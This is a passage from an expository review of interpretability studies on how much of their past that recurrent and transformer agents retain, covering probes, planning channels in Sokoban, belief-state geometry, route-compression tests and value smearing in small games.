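The main agent had a GRU with 512 units and trained for 3 billion steps. In a new arena, it first made widening loops around its starting point, then moved more directly between patches it had already found. Agents without a recurrent memory got stuck in small loops and died much sooner, so the task requires some history.

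Simmons-Edler and colleagues also trained the agent on a second objective, reporting its current position relative to where it started. Training penalizes the squared error ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖², where pₜ is the true position and p̂ₜ is the agent's estimate. The probe results depend heavily on this objective.

For each time lag, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict from the agent's current hidden state where it had been that many steps earlier, or would be that many steps later. They trained the probes on the first 75% of each episode and tested them on the rest, so that similar neighboring steps could not inflate the scores. They also used arenas that the agent had not trained in, and varied the number of arenas to check that the probes weren't relying on any one arena's layout.

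The probes predicted the agent's position better than the baseline up to 50 to 100 steps into both the past and the future, and they became more accurate as the agent's training progressed. The baseline reflected how far the agent moves on average, and a probe using only the agent's current position would be wrong by about that distance. Beating the baseline therefore requires more information, but not necessarily a record of the path. If the hidden state also contains the direction of travel, the probe can extrapolate backward and forward from the present.

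When Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained agents on reward alone, without the position objective, linear probes could decode past and future positions no better than chance. These agents also earned less reward in large arenas, but not in small ones. The researchers conclude that the agents did worse because they could not encode their position. That is plausible, although the agents' movements looked much the same without the objective. The agents may have stored their position in a form that the linear probes missed, or navigated using something simpler.

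### How much of the path does a forager need?

A foraging agent needs to track where food is likely to be, how to get there from its current position, and perhaps how long ago it last visited each patch, but not which way it walked around a lake to reach its last meal. Even the position objective doesn't require remembering the route, because the agent can add its latest move to its previous position estimate and then discard the old estimate.

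The time scales also suggest that the probes did not measure the memory most useful for foraging. A trained agent ate about once every 95 steps, so the decoded path covers roughly the time between two meals, but the location of a patch can stay useful for thousands of steps.

The agents' behavior provides evidence of longer memories. Simmons-Edler and colleagues analyzed 7,978 decisions to return to a patch and found that the agents preferred patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows. These two factors were by far the strongest of the seven in their statistical model. In a later article with the same title as the study, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) take this as evidence that the agent tracks each patch's history over hundreds or thousands of steps.

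If they are right, the agent uses one piece of information about its path, which is when it last visited each patch. But distance was not one of the seven factors, and recently visited patches are often nearby. An agent that went to the closest food it knew of would also seem to prefer recently visited patches. Researchers could check this by comparing the agent's choices between patches that are equally far away.

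### Reading the future by mistake

The same article treats the decoding of future positions as a strong indicator of planning. It describes memory as necessary for survival in ForageWorld, and planning as a useful ability that the agents learned without needing it. However, agents tend to keep moving in the same direction, so a probe that appears to detect a plan can be detecting only a trace of past movement, or the reverse.

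Suppose an agent walks east along a corridor at one square per step. Ten steps ago it was ten squares to the west, and ten steps from now it will be ten squares to the east. A hidden state that contains only "heading east" is enough to predict both positions, even though it holds no record of the path and no plan.

The more predictable an agent's movement is, the harder it is to tell with a probe whether the agent stores a memory of its path or a plan. Along one axis, let P be the agent's displacement over the last k steps, F its displacement over the next k, and ρ the correlation between them. If the hidden state stores P and has no other information about F, a linear probe can still explain a share ρ² of the variation in F, which is 64% when ρ is 0.8. A network that stores only a plan for F will appear to remember P to the same extent.

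An agent's next action is readable for an even simpler reason. The policy computes it from the hidden state, so the action has to be there whether or not the agent plans any further ahead. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) applied linear probes to the LSTM memory of a simulated drone that had to avoid other aircraft. The next action was the easiest to read, scoring 0.91, compared with 0.80 to 0.86 for the drone's current position.

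In ForageWorld, the probes for past and future positions relied on overlapping sets of units, and the overlap shrank at longer time lags. We would expect this if direction of travel explains much of the probes' success at short lags and something more specific explains it at longer ones. A more convincing test would use the probes where the agent's past path does not determine its future one, such as at junctions that it enters by the same route but leaves by different ones. Researchers could also add the agent's recent displacement to the baseline.

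The blind agents provide a test of this kind because they often had to turn back. Decoders could recover the agents' positions from 100 steps earlier, but they predicted future positions better than chance only at short range. Further ahead, they did no better than chance in meters, and worse than chance when Wijmans and colleagues measured the error relative to the distance traveled. The largest errors came when the agent backtracked. An agent with information about a dead end ahead would have gone another way, so it makes sense that its memory did not include the later backtracking. The difference between past and future decoding suggests that the agents' memory of past positions was not just a record of a planned route.

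### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is close to the opposite case. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets, and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable because boxes can't be pulled. The game is fully observable, so the agent doesn't need to know its past moves. A recurrent memory can still help by letting the agent continue a calculation from one step to the next.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent whose memory is a grid matching the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, if either happened. The probes did far better when given the agent's memory than when given the raw board.

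One experiment makes it unlikely that the probes were reading past moves. The researchers forced the agent to stand still for the first five steps of an episode, which gave its network 15 extra rounds of computation. The probes' predictions improved over those rounds, even though the agent had no path to remember yet.

Bush and colleagues then changed the agent's plan directly. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' directions to the agent's memory to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as planned. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer. Interventions on a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of levels. Random directions of similar size worked in at most 34%, so the agent does use the information that the probes decode.

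*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found a simpler description of the plan in another agent with the same architecture. Individual channels of the agent's memory become active on the squares where it will move, or push a box, in a particular direction. The paper identified 59 of the 96 channels as these path channels. Erasing what they carried over from the previous step reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing the same to 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3%.

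The network deletes each move from its plan after the agent makes it. When the next observation shows the agent or box in its new position, the network adds a signal of the opposite sign at that square, which erases the planned move. The plan gets shorter as the agent carries it out, and the path channels don't become a record of where the agent has been. Traces of past moves might still survive elsewhere, since 21 channels had no clear interpretation.

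Earlier probes on this kind of agent gave weight both to path channels and to channels that merely correlated with them. When researchers tried to change the agent's next action, editing the path channels for the agent's own movement succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for editing along a probe's direction. A probe can thus predict the future path well even when part of its weight is on the wrong channels.

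A plan can itself contain excess history. The network carries a partial plan forward from step to step, and the outcome can depend on how far that plan had got. A plan worked out afresh from the board at every step would add nothing to the task state. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this dependence in a level where a box could reach its target by a path of 7 squares or one of 13. They wrote both paths into the agent's starting memory with two squares missing from each, and the agent chose the longer path. When they kept the board the same but left three squares out of the longer path and two out of the shorter, it chose the shorter. The researchers set these memories by hand, so it remains open how often an agent's own earlier moves would leave it in such a state.

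### Where the record is kept

Agents sometimes use their path to remember something else. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) describes a transformer agent with a context of only three steps that had to remember whether it had seen a circle or a key. The agent learned to follow a different path after each cue, so long after the cue had left its context, its recent observations still showed which path it was on and therefore which cue it had seen. Another agent, with a context of five steps and information about time, instead waited for a different number of steps after each cue.

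This agent remembers the cue only through the path it took. The task state contains just the cue and the agent's current surroundings, and either path would do, but the agent's strategy makes the route necessary. A probe that read the route from its activations would therefore have found only what the agent needs for the task. To tell whether a remembered route is excess, researchers need to check whether it still predicts anything useful under the agent's own policy.

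A network can also fail to keep a readable record of its past actions, even when training pushes it to. In *From Prediction to Self*, Ye (2026) trained a network built around a 192-unit GRU to predict a four-channel signal. Bursts of random actions shifted one channel. An extra training objective pushed the network to distinguish acting now, having acted within the last 50 steps, and having been inactive for longer. A linear probe recognized only 12.3% of the steps shortly after a burst.

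The actions had no lasting effect on the signal, so the network needed to remember them only for the extra objective, not for prediction. Ye also tried a more flexible probe, which recognized just 1.4%, and concluded that the information was absent. But that probe had ended up guessing the most common answer, so its result is poor evidence for that conclusion.

Ye then gave the network one more input, a running trace τ of its recent actions a:

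τ(t) = 0.95 · τ(t − 1) + 0.05 · |a(t)|

Recognition rose to 56.5%. After 50 quiet steps, the trace still has about 8% of the value it had at the end of the burst, so the new input held much of the information that the network would otherwise have had to retain itself.

This is a narrow counterexample to the idea that recurrent networks always keep a readable record of what they have done. It comes from a single training run of a network that neither navigated nor learned from reward. Ye also blocked the training signal from flowing back through earlier steps along the action pathway, which makes it harder for the network to learn what to carry forward. The blind agents, by contrast, received their previous action and exact position at every step, and their training could reward them for keeping whatever they would need later. Varying those inputs while holding the task fixed would show how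 much of an agent's readable path comes from its memory and how much from the inputs.

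## Do transformers treat different histories of the same state alike?

Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer can access its whole context at every step. It computes a separate activation vector for every token, and at each layer, attention lets the current position read from the vectors at earlier positions. In language models, positions can only read backward, so later text never changes vectors already computed. The vectors for an early detour therefore remain available as long as the text describing it stays in the context.

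The question is therefore whether the vector at the current position, where the network computes its next output, still depends on which history led to the task state. If the vector is almost the same after two such histories, the network has merged them. The two vectors will practically never be identical, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved. Merging is also less final than in a recurrent network, because the next position can attend to the original tokens and recover a difference that had little effect on the current vector.

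### A fractal of beliefs

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on strings from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step, and an observer sees only the symbols. The residual stream is the vector at each position to which every layer adds its output.

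Their first process, Mess3, has three hidden states, each with its own letter. At every step it stays in its state with probability 90% and moves to each of the other two with probability 5%. It then emits the letter of its current state 85% of the time and each of the other letters 7.5% of the time. After a single A, an observer should give the three states probabilities of 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. After A and then B, the probabilities are 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05, while after B and then A they are 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05. Unlike with the coin, the order matters, because the hidden state can change and recent letters are better evidence of its current value.

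Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Plotted this way, the beliefs after all possible strings form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues could calculate this fractal before looking inside any network, so it was an unusually specific prediction.

Their transformer had four layers, a residual stream of 64 numbers and a context of ten tokens, and it learned only to predict the next letter. For every possible string i, the researchers recorded the final residual stream aᵢ and calculated the correct belief bᵢ. They then used linear regression to find the matrix W and offset c that minimize

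Σᵢ ‖bᵢ − (W aᵢ + c)‖²

The fitted points reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The regression has only 195 adjustable numbers, and there are 88,572 strings of up to ten letters, so it was unlikely to produce the pattern by itself. As a check, the researchers fitted a regression to 20% of the data, and it did about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the strings, the regression placed every string at the center of the triangle. The fractal also sharpened gradually over training, so random weights alone did not produce it.

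Mess3 is a poor test of merging, however, because different strings generally lead to different beliefs. The second process, RRXOR, is a better test. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. An observer does not know at first where each group of three begins. There are only 36 possible belief states, so many strings lead to the same one. For example, once the observer knows where the groups begin, the complete groups 011 and 101 both lead to the belief that a new group is about to start.

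The regression could recover the RRXOR belief from the residual streams of all layers combined, but not from any single layer. Distances between belief states in the fitted projection closely matched the true distances (R² = 0.95) and matched the differences in next-bit predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The transformer therefore distinguishes situations that call for the same prediction now but different predictions later.

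Such distinctions were hard to find in the final layer, where the architecture allows the network to drop them. In each layer, later positions can attend to that layer's inputs at earlier positions, but they never receive the final layer's output. If information is relevant only to later symbols, the network can therefore leave it out of that output without making its predictions worse.

### The rest of the residual stream

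The regression ignores every direction that does not help predict the belief, so a network with a good fit could also keep other information, as with the recurrent networks. In the Mess3 network, the belief occupies two dimensions of the residual stream, and Shai and colleagues did not examine the other 62.

RRXOR would be a better process for testing whether a network also keeps unneeded history. Researchers could measure the distance between the full vectors after histories ending in 011 and 101, and compare it with the distance between vectors after histories that justify different beliefs. The two endings have the same length and final bit, so a large distance between their vectors would mean that the network keeps a record of the earlier bits.

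A failed regression would not show that a transformer treats different histories of the same state differently, either. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the belief linearly.

### How attention builds a belief

Bayesian updating is sequential, since each new belief depends on the previous one. Attention instead adds up contributions from all earlier positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 reconciles the two. After attention, its residual stream approximately encodes

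P(S) + Σₛ [P(S | zₛ) − P(S)]

Here S is the current hidden state and zₛ is the token at position s. The first term is the best guess without any context. Each bracket is the correction that one token would justify if the observer had seen no others.

In one version of Mess3, the process stays in the same state 70% of the time and emits the matching letter 60% of the time. An A at the current step raises the probability of its matching state from 0.33 to 0.60, a correction of 0.27. An A one step earlier adds 0.55 times as much, or 0.15. Adding both corrections to 0.33 gives 0.75 for two As in a row, close to the 0.73 from exact updating. For a long run of As, the sum reaches 0.93, but the correct probability is 0.82. The sum is too high because it adds a correction for every A without accounting for how likely the earlier As had already made the state.

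The second half of the layer is a small network called an MLP, which works on each position separately and corrects such errors. Plots of the residual stream show a fractal that matches the formula before the MLP and a different one that matches the true beliefs after it.

The factor of 0.55 follows from the process and equals 1 − 3x, where x is the chance of moving to one particular other state, here 15%. Piotrowski and colleagues found that attention weights were multiplied by close to 0.55 for each step into the past and hardly depended on which letters were there. Through training, the current position had come to discount old letters at about the rate they lose predictive value.

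This is good evidence of selective forgetting at the current position, but the forgetting is gradual. The sum has the same form as the hidden state of an untrained linear network, whose later digits can preserve the order of the inputs. A transformer may also preserve this order, with the oldest letters in the least significant digits.

The theory also predicted that a transformer with a single attention head, the unit that computes one set of weights, would not learn the full belief when x is above one third. The factor is then negative, so a letter counts as evidence for a state at one distance and against it at the next, but attention weights cannot be negative. The single-head transformer learned an incomplete version of the belief, and adding a second head solved the problem. The formula fits the measurements best when the process emits the matching letter between 20% and 60% of the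 time, and deviates from them outside that range. Both studies used small networks that predicted strings and took no actions.

### Two routes to the same intersection

A more direct test for merging compares what the model does next after two histories that end in the same state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did this with directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination, a series of moves such as "north" or "east", and an end marker. The valid continuations depend only on the current intersection and the destination, so that pair is the state.

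The researchers trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters on three sets of routes: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps whose street lengths they had altered at random to imitate traffic, and random walks.

Their compression test works as follows:

1. Pick a state, and two different routes of equal length that lead to it.
2. Generate 30 continuations with the model after the first route, using only moves to which it gives a probability above 1%.
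3. Check whether the model also gives every one of those moves a probability above 1% after the second route.
4. Score the pair 1 if all the moves pass and 0 if any fails.

The distinction test takes routes to two different states and looks for continuations that are possible from one state but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also treats as possible after one route but not the other. Precision is the share of continuations the model separates in this way that are in fact possible from only one of the states.

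| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A linear probe can read the current location almost perfectly from the activations of the model trained on random walks. The model also tells different states apart almost perfectly. Yet for half the states, it fails to treat two routes to the same place alike, so its output depends on the route as well as the current state.

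The compression test is strict, since a single move whose probability drops from 1.1% to 0.9% is enough to fail a pair. When Vafa and colleagues looked only one move ahead, the random-walk model scored 100%, so the failures come from differences that are rare at any given step but appear somewhere in a long continuation. These failures probably cluster in particular pairs of routes, because the researchers report that the number of sampled continuations makes little difference to the score. If the differences were random, sampling more continuations would steadily lower the score, and a disagreement at one move in 2,000 would fail about half of all pairs, assuming continuations of about 50 moves.

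### Fragile under detours

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether this matters for finding a route. As each model generated directions, they sometimes replaced its move with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. Without these detours, the model trained on shortest paths produced a valid route 99% of the time. This fell to 69% with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, and to 8% with a 10% chance. For the model trained with traffic, the figure fell from 96% to 52% and then to 3%. The random-walk model still succeeded 97% of the time when half of all moves were detours.

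Vafa and colleagues attribute the fragility to an incoherent internal map. They reconstructed the map implied by each model's directions, and even the random-walk model's map contained streets with impossible orientations. A map reconstructed from correct directions with random errors added at the same rate was much more accurate, so occasional errors do not explain the distortion.

It is less clear that failing to merge histories makes models fragile to detours. The random-walk model failed half of its compression tests but was hardly affected by detours, so an agent can let its route influence its output and still find its way. Robustness tracked the distinction scores more closely, since the two fragile models also confused different intersections with each other. Those two models were also at a disadvantage because random detours took them off the efficient routes they were trained on,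 while the random-walk model was trained on random routes.

The same pattern appeared in Othello, a board game in which different openings can produce the same position. A transformer trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 for compression, and one trained on championship games scored 0.00. With a 1% chance of a random move at each turn, the share of valid games stayed at 99% for the synthetic-game model but dropped from 100% to 66% for the championship-game model. But the synthetic dataset was also much larger, with 16 million games compared with 132,921. The amount of data cannot be the whole explanation in Manhattan, because the model trained with traffic had ten times as many training routes as the shortest-path model and scored lower on compression.

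Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models on puzzles about seating three people in three chairs. Two sets of statements that leave the same arrangements possible should permit the same further statements. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 for compression, and the other seven models scored between 0.08 and 0.53. These models are from 2023 and 2024, so the scores don't show how current models would do. The test also needs a baseline in which the same model judges the same statements twice, because an answer that changes from run to run counts as a failure to treat the two sets alike.

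### When the route is evidence

A low compression score may reflect useful memory, because the map's definition of a state can leave out information that helps with prediction. In the traffic data, each route is the shortest one on some altered map. If a taxi has just avoided an avenue, that avenue is probably slow on its map, which helps predict the taxi's later turns. A perfect predictor would therefore give different probabilities after two routes to the same intersection, even though the same streets are open. Random walks give much less reason to remember the route, so the score of 0.50 on random walks is better evidence of excess history than the 0.05 on traffic data.

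Models trained on human games provide the same kind of evidence. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained transformers to predict the next character in 16 million online chess games written as plain text. A linear probe on the larger model identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% on an untrained copy. Karvonen then trained a probe to distinguish games where White was rated below 1550 from games where White was rated above 2050. This probe was 90.5% accurate on the trained model and 69.3% accurate on the untrained copy.

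To choose the best move, a chess player needs the current board and a few facts about the past, such as castling rights. The players' ratings are irrelevant. But ratings help a lot in predicting the next move of a human game, because a weak player may miss a move that a strong one would see. An estimate of skill based on earlier blunders is therefore useful for predicting moves, even though it is more history than a player needs to win. Many language-model agents are first trained to predict text and then used for tasks that require choosing good actions.

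The probe does not show how much of this estimate comes from the game's history rather than the current board. It used activations from between turns 25 and 35, when the board already reflects how well the players have played. As in conditional probing, the right baseline would be a probe given only the board.

The model uses its estimate of the players' skill. Karvonen averaged the activations in 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average for 2,000 games by weak ones, and added the resulting vector as the model played. Against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, this raised the larger model's win rate from 69.6% to 72.3%, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 11.9%. The increase was much larger in games that began with 20 random moves, from 16.7% to 43.2%. One explanation is that the model treats the random opening as evidence of weak players and so predicts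 weak moves, even though it could play better from those positions.

### Histories that demand the same future

For language-model agents, researchers rarely have a map or a board that defines the state. Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Dude, Where's My State?*, define it by the work that remains. Let F(x, u) be the correct output after history x and future inputs u. Two histories x and x′ are continuation-equivalent if

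F(x, u) = F(x′, u) for every allowed u

If there are N groups of equivalent histories, an agent must retain at least log₂ N bits from the past to be sure of finishing correctly. Mehrotra and colleagues call this the execution information requirement. It is related to causal states, but it requires correct outputs in every case and doesn't use probabilities. It is also related to the compression test, since both rest on a theorem from the 1950s that identifies a state with the continuations it permits.

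In one example, a coding agent has explored a bug in six different ways. It now only has to name the file to edit and say whether a function should return a date with or without a time zone. The six histories lead to only four different answers, so the task requires log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Telling all six histories apart would take log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, an excess of 0.58.

How much history an agent needs to retain can depend heavily on the work that remains. In one task, the agent computes a series of four-digit numbers, and each step may call for any two of the last 16 results. It therefore has to retain all 16, which takes about 213 bits. If the rest of the task needed only a four-digit running total, 13.3 bits would be enough. An agent that kept all 16 results would store only what it needs in the first case, but far more than it needs in the second.

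Mehrotra and colleagues used such tasks to test the effect of missing information. Four leading models had to recall earlier results, some of which were no longer in their context. When the researchers restored the missing result, accuracy on the affected steps rose from 11.3% to 100%. When they inserted an irrelevant value of the same length instead, accuracy fell to 0%, perhaps because the models gave that value as their answer. The experiment shows that the models needed the missing results, but it does not measure what they do with history they could safely ignore.

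### Can a model tell what it no longer needs?

A transformer cannot mark an old vector as obsolete, so any signal that past material is no longer needed has to be computed at the current position. Two studies looked for such a signal in Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, language models that read the agents' histories without further training.

In *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) collected 72,912 decision points from 2,521 agent runs. Another language model labeled the points where the agent should condense its older history and those where it needed earlier evidence that had left its context. The researchers then trained linear probes on the vector just before the next action. They evaluated the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5.

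| Information available to the predictor | Should condense | Needs earlier evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Length of context, number of turns and similar facts | 0.758 | 0.549 |
| Vector before the next action | 0.831 | 0.765 |
| The same, with only the task and the last two interactions in view | 0.776 | 0.761 |

Context length explains most of what the first probe can predict but almost none of what the second can. More surprisingly, in the last row, the model could signal that it needed old evidence nearly as well when about three quarters of its usual input was missing. Apparently the recent steps often make it clear that something is missing. Wang, Yao and colleagues make no causal claim, and the labels are another model's estimates of what the agent needed.

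In *StateComp*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the narrower question of when a summary can safely replace a particular past interaction. An error message, for example, matters while the agent is looking for the fault but may be replaceable once the agent has written down the cause. They labeled 244,526 pairs of a past interaction and a later moment, and judged the interaction ready for replacement in 15,633 of them (6.4%). They kept the interaction in every doubtful case, so this figure is not an estimate of how much history the agents needed.

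A classifier trained on these labels combined a vector for the old interaction with one for the current state. Using it to summarize old material cut total tokens by 52% over 260 office, coding, security and web tasks, while the average reward barely changed, from 0.699 to 0.703. So a language model's activations contain readable information about whether the past still matters. But a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, performed the tasks, with old material summarized for it. The result doesn't imply that this model would have ignored the old material if that material had stayed in the context.

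### Deleting an agent's reasoning

Agents that reason in writing produce a lot of text that may be useless once they have acted on it. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) stopped an agent partway through an office task, deleted some of its earlier reasoning but kept its actions and their results, and let it continue.

| Reasoning kept | Final score |
|---|---|
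| All | 0.872 |
| Latest only | 0.872 |
| All except the latest | 0.760 |
| None | 0.675 |

If the agent can match the full score with only its latest reasoning, it didn't need the older reasoning for that score. The latest reasoning, the files or the visible results probably already contained the useful conclusions from the older reasoning. Another test fits this explanation. Clearing the agent's reasoning after it had written the relevant code to disk left the score unchanged at 0.759, although the agent then produced two and a half times as much new reasoning.

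The exact scores deserve little weight. They come from a single starting point, and in a separate comparison from a fixed office state, deleting all the reasoning raised the score from 0.675 to 0.815, a larger change than the apparent drop from losing the latest reasoning. The agent there wrote about four times as much new reasoning after the deletion, so it may have reconstructed much of what it had lost.

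Across 80 complete tasks, deleting all past reasoning raised the average reward from 0.627 to 0.718. Most of the gain came from security tasks, while rewards on coding tasks hardly changed. Old reasoning may sometimes keep an agent following a bad plan, although the study did not test this explanation.

Removing text that an agent does not need can also change what it does. Deleting a random 10% of reasoning tokens reduced the total input over a run by 61%, while deleting 20% reduced it by only 44%. The deleted words alone cannot account for savings this large and irregular, so the agents must have acted differently. Some of this difference is due to chance, since the agents chose their words at random from the model's probabilities and would have diverged even with identical histories. Repeated runs from the same unedited history would show how much of the divergence the deletions caused.

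## Does unneeded history change an agent's values and actions?

To test whether unneeded history affects an agent, researchers need a task in which they know the past is irrelevant. They can then check whether the past still influences what the agent computes or does. *POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He et al., 2025) provides ten small video games that make this check possible.

### Two versions of the same game

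Each game has a fully observable and a partially observable version, with the same rules, rewards, actions and image format but different image contents. In Battleship, the agent moves a cursor around a grid and fires at hidden ships. The full version shows every earlier hit and miss, while the partial version shows only the result under the cursor, so the agent has to remember the others. In Navigator, the agent has to reach a treasure and avoid explosives. The full version always shows the treasure and explosives, while the partial version shows them only on the first step.

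In the full versions, the current image contains everything relevant to the rest of the game, so earlier images are not needed to choose actions. They are also not needed to estimate value, which in the T-maze required more history than choosing the best action did. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) proves a general bound that covers this case. Some optimal policy needs no more history than its value function, and that value function needs no more than is required to predict both the current reward and the next observation. In a fully observable game, the current image is enough for both predictions.

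Wang and colleagues trained 2,400 agents across three difficulty levels and five random seeds. Each agent used either one of seven memory architectures, including the GRU, the LRU and a transformer, or a network with no memory. A shortcut connection carried the current image past the memory, so every agent could in principle ignore its memory in the full versions. The main training method was a simple form of Q-learning.

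The paired versions give two scores. The observability gap is how much better an architecture does on the full version of a game than on the partial one. The memory bias is how much better it does than the memory-free network on the full version, where memory isn't needed. On average, the memory bias was negative for every architecture, so memory made agents worse at games that didn't require it. A larger recurrent state tended to shrink the observability gap, but stacking too many memory layers made the memory bias more negative.

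### Value smearing

To find out which past images affect an agent's value estimates, Wang and colleagues used gradients. Let Q(a) be the agent's estimate for action a at step n, and let oₜ be the image it saw at step t. The sensitivity of the estimates to that image is

z(t) = Σₐ ‖∂Q(a)/∂oₜ‖₁

This adds up, over all actions and pixels, how strongly the estimates would respond to a slight change in the image. The recall density is the image's share of the total:

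δ(t) = z(t) / Σᵢ z(i), where i runs from 0 to n

For an agent that learns action probabilities directly, the formula uses those probabilities instead of Q. The researchers averaged the result over many episodes, aligning episodes of different lengths by the fraction completed.

Suppose each image is a single number and an agent with one action estimates its value as 0.5·o₀ + 0.1·o₁ + 1.4·o₂. The three images then have recall densities of 25%, 5% and 70%. In a fully observable game, an ideal value function would put 100% on the last image.

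The trained agents fell far short of this ideal. In the full version of every game, images from the first two-thirds of an episode had a significant effect on the final value estimates. Some of those images were almost empty, showing only traces of past actions. Wang and colleagues call this value smearing and found it in all the memory architectures. The GRU and LRU agents they examined most closely had stopped improving and varied little between seeds, so unfinished training doesn't explain the smearing.

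Smearing also appeared with two other common training methods, PPO (which learns action probabilities directly) and DQN (which learns Q-values from stored past experience). These checks were smaller. The PPO recall densities came from the easy levels, and the DQN densities came from the easy levels of three games.

An earlier study, *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning with Memoroids* (2024), measured how much the final value estimate depended on each observation in an episode, using a task in which only the last ten steps affect the reward. In all four recurrent architectures tested, the estimate also depended on observations from long before those ten steps. In one of them, Fast and Forgetful Memory, these earlier observations accounted for roughly 90% of the value estimate.

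Researchers often train recurrent agents on short segments of episodes, which may contribute to this because the training signal can't reach anything before the start of a segment. For example, a network trained on ten-step segments gets no direct correction for letting step 1 influence its value at step 50. But in the same study, the values of networks trained on whole episodes still depended on observations that were too old to matter.

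A history-dependent value could be correct in a fully observable game if the agent's later actions will depend on its history, because its future reward may then depend on that history too. Wang and colleagues ran an experiment that removes this possibility, although they designed it for another purpose. They set the discount factor to 0, so that an LRU agent playing CartPole, a pole-balancing game, had to estimate only its immediate reward. Past images still influenced the estimate. But CartPole is a weak test, because in the classic version the reward is the same at every step until the pole falls. There is therefore little in any image for the estimate to depend on, and the gradients may reflect only small errors. The ten-step task is better evidence, because the study measured values at the last step of an episode, when no later actions remain.

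### Corrupting the past

Wang and colleagues also changed the past and looked at the effect on later decisions. They recorded episodes from trained agents, added noise to a single earlier image, and ran the altered episodes through the network. To see whether the change could affect the agent's choice, they looked at relative values:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a′) over all actions a′

An agent picks the action with the highest value, so an old image that raises every action's value by 2 doesn't change its choice. The image can change the choice only if it changes some actions' values relative to others.

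One noisy image changed both the relative values and the preferred action of an LRU agent. In CartPole, the effect could last for 50 or 100 steps. The researchers call this recurrent state contamination, because the corrupted image enters the hidden state and continues to affect decisions. In an earlier version of the paper, their example at 100 steps changed the Q-values but not the chosen action. The experiments show that an old image can change an action, but they don't measure how often this happens.

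The agent has never seen a noisy image, so the layers that process images may respond to the noise in a way that has little to do with memory. The researchers therefore ran a second test in which they shuffled the first few images of an episode, so that every image was familiar and only the order was new. This also changed later values and actions, in Battleship and Minesweeper with the LRU and in CartPole with a transformer. Noise in an old image also affected agents trained with PPO and DQN.

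Shuffling solves only part of the problem, because the game could never produce the shuffled sequence as a whole. In a shuffled game of Battleship, a hit marker can disappear from the board and come back later. The agent never encountered this in training, so its memory's response is weak evidence of how it would respond to two histories that could really happen.

### Sensitive to the past, but not necessarily path-dependent

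Unlike a probe, recall density depends on whether the network uses the information it stores. In the earlier model, an irrelevant number is stored with strength a and read with weight w. A probe detects the strength a, but the gradient is w·a, which is 0 if the network ignores the number.

The gradient can also miss history that has a large effect. Suppose a unit in a T-maze agent's memory is firmly on after one cue and off after the other. A slight change to the first image won't flip the unit, so the gradient is close to 0, even though the opposite cue would make the agent turn the other way. Recall density also doesn't measure the overall strength of the influence, since the shares always add up to 1. Each image in these games has at least 49,152 numbers, so the gradient covers many pixel changes that never occur in play.

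Smearing could even occur in an agent whose values never depend on its route in normal play. Let x be the pole's angle in the current image, and let y be the angle that the memory predicts from earlier images. If the pole moves predictably, y equals x at every step. The two value functions

V = 10x and V = 6x + 4y

then always give the same answer, and the training loss cannot distinguish them. But the second one takes 40% of its value from the past. If noise in an old image shifts y by 1, the second value function is wrong by 4, while the first is unaffected. As long as nobody tampers with the images, any two histories that lead to the same angle still produce the same value.

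This fits what Wang and colleagues found and resembles their suggestion that the memory and value function may have overfitted to the paths the agent's policy produces. It also means their experiments don't show whether two ordinary routes to the same state lead to different values or actions.

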